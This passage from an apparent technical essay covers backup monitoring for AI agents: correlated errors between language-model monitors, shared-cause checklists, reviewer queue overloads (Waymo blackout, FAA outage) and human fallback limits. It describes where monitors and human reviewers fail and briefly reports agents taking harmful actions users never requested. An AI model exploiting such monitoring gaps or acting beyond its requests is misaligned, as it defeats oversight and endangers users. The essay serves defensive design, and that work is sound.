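Many of the shared mistakes were about geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which earlier use had already helped to debug.

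They cautioned that the result came from one small problem and showed only that separately written programs may be less reliable together than they would be if their failures were independent, not that such programs are useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

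*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Five coding systems running 23 models made 69 attempts in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 entry tests. In the million-case run, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

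Programs from different coding systems often made the same errors. In 87 of the 158 cross-system pairs where both programs failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was to use the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which can be different.

Ron and colleagues also grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, which cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. But one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387. Without it, the average would have been about 173. Voting worked well when one program was unusually bad, but much less well when several programs shared a mistake. The worst trios still failed on 419 cases.

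### A second language model as the backup monitor

A developer who wants a backup monitor for an AI agent will probably think first of another language model. If both monitors miss a share p of dangerous actions and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the backup misses this share of what the primary missed:

p + ρ × (1 − p)

When p is small, the result is close to ρ, so the correlation acts much like β. In the earlier example, where q is 5% and β is 10%, the correlation is 0.095. Researchers have measured much higher correlations between language models.

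Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes,

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of judges. Nine judges come out at about 2.2 votes, and with that correlation no number of judges can exceed 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so part of the shared error may be reasonable disagreement.

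A monitor that misses 5% of dangerous actions would miss about 42% of those the primary missed if their misses had a correlation of 0.39. This figure is only illustrative, because Kohli's judges were wrong about a third of the time and were doing a different task.

Correlations are higher still in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Surprising events contribute to the correlation between models, but they make people wrong together too.

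In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions and could have caught the others' errors, but there was no way of knowing which one it was.

A backup model is more likely to repeat the primary's errors if the two share a developer or a base model. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on a leaderboard of 349 open models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average. Coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points, and having the same base architecture added about 8. A company that picks the two best models on the market may also get a pair that makes similar mistakes, since accurate models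 share more of their errors.

Models from different developers can have more in common than their labels suggest. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because developers train on overlapping public data, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. A second monitor from the same developer is also likely to share servers, login systems and safety policies with the first.

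Buying the backup from a different developer reduces shared failures less than the drop in correlation suggests. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity and found that pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the researchers read the activity in another way. Much of the overlap comes from the models' error rates, which changing families does not reduce.

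Suppose the primary misses 5% of dangerous actions, and treat those two correlations as typical:

| Backup | Its own miss rate | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 5% | 0.26 | 1.5% |
| Different family, less accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 2.2% |

A backup from a different model family than the primary is the better choice only if it is nearly as accurate as one from the same family. How often two models fail together also varies far more between individual pairs than between families. Across the pairs and datasets that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A developer choosing a backup should therefore test several candidates on the primary's known misses instead of choosing by maker.

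A backup may repeat the primary's errors even if it is a different type of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when run with more effort. The cause could be shared training, a rubric that left conventions unstated or something else, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

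With three or more layers, measuring failures only in pairs can understate how often all the layers fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, while the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2.3%. The higher figure rests on 17 problems, so its exact value is uncertain. Still, anyone relying on three monitors should count the cases that all three missed.

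These studies used quiz questions, forecasts and written claims rather than dangerous actions by agents, so none of them gives a β to use in a design. Together they are strong evidence against assuming that a second language model will fail independently. A backup that works in another way is more likely to do so. If the agent's account has no permission to delete database tables, for example, a misread command can't delete them. A persuasive transcript doesn't affect permissions, though they can fail in other ways, such as when an administrator sets them wrongly.

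### How to look for shared causes

The check starts with following one case from the agent through the primary to the fallback and listing everything each step needs. The next step is to ask, for each item, what the fallback would do if that item were missing or wrong.

| What they share | Example of a joint failure | How to reduce the sharing | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | An overlong transcript crashes both monitors | Give the fallback another source, such as the database's own log, and hold any case that crashed the primary | Extra engineering and some delayed cases |
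| Software | One bug stops both | Use a separate program, ideally a short one | A second program to maintain |
| Training data or base model | Both misread the same command | Use a fixed rule, permissions or a person | More false alarms or slower decisions |
| Power and servers | One data centre goes down | Run the fallback in another region or with another provider | Paying for idle capacity |
| Network and logins | One expired password locks out both | Use separate routes and accounts | More accounts to look after |
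| Staff | An engineer installs a faulty update on both | Update them on different days | Slower releases |
| Assumptions | Both rely on a log that leaves out some actions | Ask someone outside the team to challenge the design | Staff time |

Some of these changes are easy enough to make straight away. AWS's *Minimizing correlated failures in distributed systems* recommends against changing every server at once, since an operator's mistake would then reach all of them. Amazon's teams avoid updating separate groups of data centres at the same time, and they vary the expiry times of short-term passwords. For an AI monitor, that could mean updating the fallback a week after the primary and giving it its own login. The article also warns that a backup can be overloaded when everybody switches to it at once.

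NATS uses separate backup software for radar and for radio contact with aircraft, but not for flight plans, because of the cost of developing, integrating and checking a second system. It estimated that entering plans by hand at 80% of the automated capacity would take about 200 extra staff, cost £10.75 million a year and lead to more errors. To pay for themselves, the staff would have to prevent a failure like the one in 2023 every seven to nine years. The independent review agreed that the expense wasn't justified, but wanted NATS to look for cheaper improvements.

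Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions much cheaper to write. The programs in the experiment by Ron and colleagues were also cheap, but many contained the same mistake. Checking a new version for shared errors may now cost more than producing it.

Using a second developer's model as the monitor means another contract, another set of prompts and thresholds to tune, and another company that sees the code and data in the transcripts. For a low-risk agent, a drop from 2.0% to 1.5% may not be worth the trouble. A fixed rule that covers the few worst actions is often a better use of the money.

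The hardest thing to keep separate between a primary and its backup is the specification they work from. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that no matter how many models are in a group, they still judge the work against a specification that they didn't write and can't question. If a company's policy wrongly says the test database holds no real data, every monitor that follows the policy will let an agent wipe it. Adding another model won't fix this, but a person who knows the database might notice the mistake.

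After removing the shared failures they can, developers should measure those that remain by running the fallback on cases the primary missed, and repeat the measurement whenever either model changes. If they don't have enough cases with known answers, a method from Gorbett and colleagues can find some shared errors without them. Each monitor is separately given two opposite claims, such as "this command deletes customer data" and "this command deletes no customer data". If both monitors accept both claims, they are both wrong about the same claim, even if nobody knows which one is false.

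After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both monitors accept the false claim and reject the true one. A poor result is therefore a good reason to look for another backup, but a good result doesn't show that the two monitors fail independently.

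## Sizing the fallback for many calls at once

A shared cause can send a working backup more cases than it can handle. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, and each needs a decision from a human reviewer once every ten hours on average, so the reviewers get about 100 calls an hour. If the agents run into trouble independently, the calls follow a Poisson distribution, and more than 140 arrive in an hour only about once in two years. But if the monitor goes down and every agent turns to a reviewer instead, 1,000 calls arrive within minutes. That event adds only about 0.1% to the year's calls, so the risk doesn't show up in the average.

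Calls to the fallback come in clusters because whatever defeats the primary defence in one place usually defeats it in many. The fallback should be sized for the most calls a single cause could produce, and for how quickly they could arrive.

### The Waymo blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had hundreds of cars on the streets. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. If it is unsure, it asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go and waits for an answer. The driving software is the primary defence, the assistant is the fallback, and waiting is the safe mode.

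This worked most of the time. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution during its early deployment and hadn't yet adapted it to a much larger fleet.

Waymo (2026) gave its own timeline in a filing to the state regulator. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, drawing on emergency call and dispatch records.

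| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and replies slow down |
| After 5:14 pm | A stalled Waymo car stops an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
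| After 5:36 pm | Another blocks a fire crew on its way to a burning building |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city gets more reports of problem cars than at any other time |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had causes other than the blackout, such as ordinary congestion. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had at first refused to give the number of stops, citing trade secrets. The city still lacks data on how long the stops lasted, which matters more because a stop that is a nuisance at three minutes can close a street if it lasts an hour.

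SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because staff were busy with the emergency. Seven of the incidents involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

The surge also overloaded the phone line that emergency services use to get a Waymo car moved. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The line had already performed badly in June 2025, when it took five calls from dispatchers and a text message from the mayor before Waymo dealt with the problem. The same event therefore overloaded both of Waymo's human fallbacks, one for cars that needed help deciding what to do and one for cars that were in the way.

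Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). If all 829 cars had asked for help at once and each request had taken a minute, 70 assistants would have needed 12 minutes to answer them, and many of the cars would have reached another dark signal soon afterwards. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Myrna Melgar, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, called Waymo's support "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for disasters.

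Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic, The Voice SF reported. Both reasons are understandable, but acting on them meant that Waymo didn't decide to stop until after the queue had formed. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the blackout was foreseeable because "California loses power all the time."

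The way Waymo managed the requests may also have contributed. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that poor sorting and assigning of requests could make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of assistants would cause. He also noticed that some stalled cars were blocking others. An assistant who helps a blocked car first can't get it moving until the cars ahead are cleared.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. At the hearing, the company also described a triage system and more training for the staff who answer the emergency line, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo gave no figure for extra staff to handle surges. Marking the region is probably the most useful change, because one person's decision can replace separate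 requests from hundreds of cars. It also adds a new risk, because a mistake in that decision affects every car in the region.

Later events suggest partial improvement. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A fix for dark signals would have done little to prevent this. Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm on 18 November and then paused service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. At least two cars still stalled, and one of them blocked a flooded intersection.

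### How a queue builds up and clears

A team that looks too large on most days can fall hours behind. Suppose 20 people review an AI system's flagged actions and each case takes two minutes, so together they clear 600 cases an hour. In a normal hour 200 cases arrive, and the reviewers are idle two thirds of the time. Then the monitor fails, and 1,500 cases an hour arrive for two hours.

backlog = (surge rate − capacity) × length of surge = (1,500 − 600) × 2 = 1,800 cases

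longest wait = backlog / capacity = 1,800 / 600 = 3 hours

time to clear = backlog / (capacity − normal rate) = 1,800 / (600 − 200) = 4.5 hours

The two-hour surge therefore causes delays for six and a half hours. Over the whole day, arrivals average 308 an hour, about half what the team can handle.

The result depends heavily on how long each case takes. If reviewers need three minutes instead of two because the cases are unfamiliar, the backlog grows to 2,200 cases, the longest wait to five and a half hours, and the time to clear the queue to 11 hours. Reviewers may also judge less carefully under pressure, which this calculation doesn't include.

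Keeping up with the surge would take 50 reviewers, who would be idle 87% of the time in a normal hour. Allowing a ten-minute wait reduces the number only to 47. Shortening the surge helps much more. If engineers restore the monitor after ten minutes, the original 20 reviewers have only 150 cases waiting, and the longest wait is 15 minutes. Doubling the team to 40 without shortening the surge gives a longest wait of 30 minutes. A quick way to restart the monitor or undo a bad update may therefore be a better use of money than more reviewers.

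Deadlines can make the reviewers' work useless. Suppose an agent gives up on a case after ten minutes, but the case stays in the queue. Cases that arrive after about the seventh minute of the surge expire before anybody opens them. If the reviewers work through the queue in order, they spend more than six hours judging expired cases. The software should remove a case from the queue when the agent stops waiting for it.

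Suppose instead that each agent submits its case three more times while it waits. The normal 200 cases an hour become 800 submissions, but the reviewers can clear only 600, three times the normal load. The queue therefore keeps growing even after the surge is over.

### Overloads that persist or spread

A metastable failure is an overload that continues after its cause has gone. A trigger, such as a surge, starts it, and a feedback loop, such as repeated requests, sustains it. In one simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queue was still full ten minutes after the load had fallen.

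Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally gets 30. Unanswered requests are resent every four steps. The server recovers after a short surge. After a longer one, the number of unanswered requests grows without limit, even though only 30 new ones arrive per step, because the server spends much of its capacity on copies of requests it has already answered.

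*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises earlier research on 22 such failures at 11 organisations. That research attributed at least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade to this type of failure. In the paper's example, a system that can handle 300 requests a second is receiving 280. When responses become too slow, every user's software tries again, and the load doubles to 560.

Engineers usually respond by turning some requests away, but according to Farahbakhsh and colleagues, a failure already under way may end only when they restart the system or cut off communication. In their simulation, increasing the wait between successive retries prevents the failure. Putting retries in a separate queue behind the original requests also works and avoids the extra delay. Repeated submissions can overload human reviewers in the same way, and the simplest precaution is to give each case one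 entry in the queue, however often the agent submits it.

A fallback can also spread an overload to a working system. Amazon's outage of around 2001 began with a feature that showed up-to-date shipping speeds for each product. The shipping data was in a supply chain database that couldn't handle the website's traffic, so the team put a cache, a store of recent answers, on each web server. If the cache failed, the server would fall back to querying the database directly.

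This worked for months. Then the caches all failed at around the same time, and every web server queried the database at once, which locked it up. No pages loaded because the web servers were all waiting for the database. Amazon's warehouses relied on the same database, and they stopped worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would still have seen pages, but without shipping speeds.

The fallback sent all the traffic to the component the caches were meant to protect. If a cache answers 95% of queries, for example, the database behind it gets 20 times its usual load when the cache fails. Gabrielson of AWS points out that switching off one server's cache would not have revealed the problem, which appeared only when many caches failed together. An AI company could make the same mistake by using a small, cheap monitor for most actions and an expensive one as its fallback. The expensive monitor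 may easily handle the few actions usually referred to it, but not all the traffic. If it also protects a more dangerous system, overloading it leaves that system unprotected too.

### The US air traffic failure of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, a flood of messages disrupted the telecommunications network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*. Radar feeds and communications with aircraft deteriorated at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The FAA stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 pm until 8:15 pm Eastern time.

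During the flood, controllers across those 17 centres reported intermittent signals at times on both their primary and backup lines, according to *FAA leader to face Congress* (Funk, 2026). But some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. It is less clear why the flood reached the backup lines, but they may have depended on some of the same network equipment.

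Accounts of the cause differ. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which became apparent when it installed a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. The head of the FAA told Congress that the contractor had installed the router on a flawed fibre optic line, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). The router's manufacturer says the device worked as the installer had configured it. All three explanations could be partly true. The FAA has found no sign of a cyberattack.

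Technicians had installed the same kind of device on the network at least 68 times before without trouble, but that clean record proved as little as the UK flight-plan system's.

The network stabilised when L3Harris blocked two sites, the one in El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. That suggests the overload depended on a continuing source and wasn't a metastable failure. The FAA then switched off the broadcast function on the routers involved and on about 60 similar ones. The equivalent for AI agents is a cap on how many cases each agent can send to the reviewers and a quick way to disconnect any agent that exceeds it.

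### Ways to handle a surge

The remedies differ mainly in who waits and who goes without a review. The table applies each one to the surge of 1,500 cases an hour for two hours, with 20 reviewers.

| Remedy | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | The last case waits 3 hours | Urgent cases wait as long as trivial ones |
| Shed load: turn cases away when 100 are waiting | Nobody waits over 10 minutes, but 1,700 of the 3,000 cases get no review | It needs a safe answer for those cases |
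| Rank cases: review the most urgent tenth first | Urgent cases get an answer almost at once, and the last routine one waits just over 3 hours | A wrongly ranked case may wait for hours |
| Limit the primary: let agents raise only 600 cases an hour | No queue forms, but agents hold back 1,800 cases' worth of work | Agents must be able to pause safely |
| Reserve staff: add 30 reviewers after half an hour | Nobody waits over 18 minutes | The reserves cost money and need training |
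| Default: apply a fixed answer after 10 minutes | 1,700 cases get the default | The default may be wrong for some of them |

Load shedding and a timed default leave the same number of cases without a review. Shedding gives the agent an answer immediately, so it can start on other work. A timed default gives each case a chance of review before the automatic answer applies, but the agent may hold a database lock for ten minutes while it waits. Either way, more than half of the cases in this surge get an automatic answer, so what that answer is matters more than the quality of the reviewers. Waymo's default was to keep waiting, which is harmless in a parking space but not in the middle of an intersection. An agent's default could be to refuse anything irreversible and allow read-only work.

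Ranking takes little effort and protects the cases that matter most, provided it doesn't rely on the monitor that has just failed. A fixed list of dangerous commands is cruder than a model's judgement but still works when the model is down. But ranking doesn't reduce the total backlog. If half of the surge is urgent, 750 urgent cases arrive each hour for 600 slots, so even the urgent cases form a long queue.

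The FAA's ground stop was a limit on the primary that kept new aircraft from adding to the controllers' work while they landed those already in the air. Such a limit has an extra advantage when the cause is a broken monitor, because the agents can send the work they held back to the monitor once it recovers, and most of it never needs a reviewer. The same applies to cases already in the queue. But the limit has to start early. Waymo's suspension at 5:55 pm came too late to help the ambulance already waiting behind one of its cars.

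Reserve staff help only if they arrive quickly. If the 30 extra reviewers take an hour to start instead of half an hour, the longest wait doubles from 18 to 36 minutes. A company that shares its reserves between several products, or hires them from the same agency as its competitors, should also ask what happens if everyone needs them on the same day.

For many AI systems, it would be sensible to limit the agents as soon as calls rise sharply, rank the calls that still get through, and apply a safe default to any left after ten minutes. Reviewers should also be able to answer one question for a whole group of cases, as Waymo now does for a blacked-out region. If 1,300 of the cases come from the same bad update, reviewers could then judge them together.

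### A fallback with capacity to spare

All these remedies ration a fallback with limited capacity. Another option is to choose a fallback that can take the full load, which is how the delivery company DoorDash answers the kind of scepticism that Amazon's outage inspired. *Improving Fault Tolerance with RPC Fallbacks in DoorDash’s Microservices* (Gjoni, 2022) describes the service that supplies the company's apps with text in each user's language. The service already had retries and failover, but neither helps if the network link stays broken, a bug reaches every server or the shared database goes down.

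DoorDash therefore has the service regularly save its answers as files in Amazon's S3 storage. If a request fails after several attempts, the app's software reads the saved file instead. The text may be slightly out of date, but the user can still place an order. Engineers can switch between the service and the saved files during an incident without reinstalling software.

Gjoni argues that two independent paths that each work 90% of the time give a combined reliability of 99%. That figure requires the paths to be fully independent, and DoorDash's are only partly so. If the translation service goes down, the stored files are still available, but a wrong translation in the database ends up in the files too. DoorDash keeps older versions so it can revert to them. The article makes a good argument for the design but gives no results from a real outage.

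DoorDash's servers fall back to a storage system built for far more traffic than one company's translations generate. This avoids the worst problem with Amazon's fallback, which relied on a database already known to be unable to carry the traffic. Reading a finished file also takes less work than producing a new answer. AWS similarly recommends sending data to the machines that need it before anything goes wrong, as an alternative to fallback. For example, it gives its servers login credentials that stay valid for many hours, so the servers keep working if new credentials stop arriving for a while.

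An AI company can prepare some of its monitor's decisions in the same way. Each machine that runs an agent could store a short list of commands that are always allowed and another of those always forbidden. If the monitor goes down, each machine checks its own lists, so 1,000 agents can run checks at once without a queue. Only commands on neither list need a reviewer. If the lists cover 80% of the 1,500 cases an hour, 20 reviewers can clear the remaining 300 with half their time to spare.

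## Relying on people as the fallback

A reviewer with an empty queue can still fail when an AI system hands over a case. The reviewer has to respond in time, spot the danger, know what to do about it and have the power to do it, often after weeks in which nothing went wrong.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why relying on people as the fallback is so hard. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. But their skills fade while the machine does the work, and nobody can watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. A failure usually means something unusual is happening, so the person taking over needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the systems that fail least may need the most spending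 on training, because their operators get the least practice. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, but her argument applies to any standby reviewer.

### Time to take over

The best measurements come from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments, nearly all in simulators, in which drivers had to take over from an automated car. The average takeover took 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 82 metres. Averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because drivers took longer when they had more time. Drivers took 0.87 seconds when they had to brake for a red stop sign and 19.8 seconds when they had a 60-second countdown.

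Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment. The last column below gives a rough equivalent for someone who reviews an AI agent's actions.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Equivalent for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time instead of little | 1.35 s longer | A distant deadline |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer | Being in the middle of other work |
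| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer | Being asleep while on call |
| Alert by sound instead of only on a display | 1.41 s shorter | A phone call instead of a dashboard message |
| Second takeover in the experiment | 1.00 s shorter | A recent drill |
| Being able to see the request coming | 0.54 s shorter | A warning that the monitor is struggling |

The figures for closed eyes, sound and advance warning each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers on their second takeover also know what the experiment is about, so practice may explain only part of the difference from their first. The benefit of having any alert is also uncertain. An alert saved 0.58 seconds in this analysis, but the *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports that alerts cut takeover time by about 65%.

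Designing for the average driver would leave many drivers too little time. Conditions with longer average times had a much wider spread between drivers (a correlation of 0.82). With the 60-second countdown, the average was 19.8 seconds and the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds. If those times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for response times, about two drivers in five need longer than the average, and about one in a hundred needs more than 50 seconds.

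A driver can take over quickly but drive poorly afterwards. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the analysis covered how long people took to take over, not how well they then drove. In an earlier review of eleven studies, which Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with more time responded more slowly but drove better afterwards. According to that review, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. Yet drivers who get seven seconds take over after about three on average, presumably with their hands on the wheel well before they understand the traffic.

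The exact times for drivers don't apply to people reviewing AI agents, because a driver looks up and sees a road, whereas a reviewer may have to read an hour of an agent's work. Suppose a reviewer takes four minutes on average to notice an alert, one to log in and five to read what happened. That adds up to ten minutes, so if the agent applies a default after ten minutes, close to half of the answers will come too late. A company should time its own reviewers, from the alert to a correct decision, and make the wait long enough for the slow ones.

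### Attention when danger is rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that first measured this. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Psychologists explain the effect with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell targets from other things (sensitivity, d′) from how much evidence they want before they report one (the criterion, c). If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution,

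miss rate = Φ(c − d′/2)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−c − d′/2)

With d′ at 2.56 and c at 0, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both 10%. If c rises to 1 with d′ unchanged, the miss rate rises to 39% and the false-alarm rate falls to 1.1%. When only 1% of cases are dangerous, this stricter criterion cuts total mistakes from 10% of cases to 1.5%, so the reviewer looks more accurate while missing about four times as many dangerous cases.

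Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not clearly change. Radiologists and airport screeners were no less prone to this effect than novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because some weaker results were never published, so the true shift in criterion could be smaller.

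People may miss extremely rare items even more often. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, shorter shifts might help more than advice to be suspicious.

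The trigger determines how rare danger is among the cases a fallback reviewer sees. In the earlier example of a classifier that flags rare harmful requests, only one flagged request in 112 was harmful. If the laboratory rates applied, a reviewer would miss about 30% of the 90 harmful requests flagged, or 27. If half the flags were correct, the reviewer would miss about 7%, or six. A more precise trigger therefore saves reviewers time and probably helps them catch a larger share of the harmful requests they see. The experiments used material such as letters and X-ray images, so the exact rates won't carry over to commands and transcripts.

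Users of coding agents behave much as these experiments would predict. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and it earlier gave the figure as 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous, but they must at least be reading it.

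Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had made the rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company that counts its users as a fallback should check how many of them still get the prompts.

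Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model did the grading, and users chose their own mode, so differences in the kind of work may explain some of the gap. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That makes sense for someone who reads every line of a single important change, but routine approval gives little protection, as testers in Anthropic's study showed by approving 86% of dangerous commands.

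### Skill after months of AI help

The most discussed evidence on fading skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

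The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

There are good reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that people with such long experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that their habits had changed instead. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the extra work to the suspension of Poland's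 screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The mix of patients may have changed as well, though the drop in detection remained after adjustment for age and sex. Detection rates fell most at the clinics that started with the highest rates, which would be expected if those rates were partly luck.

Detection with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also below the rate before the AI was introduced, though not significantly. Heavier workloads or different patients would lower both rates, whereas a loss of unaided skill should mainly lower the rate without AI.

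In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change skill reallocation, because doctors who can rely on the AI to spot polyps may put their effort into other parts of the examination. They think this becomes unsafe only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

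A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

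| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

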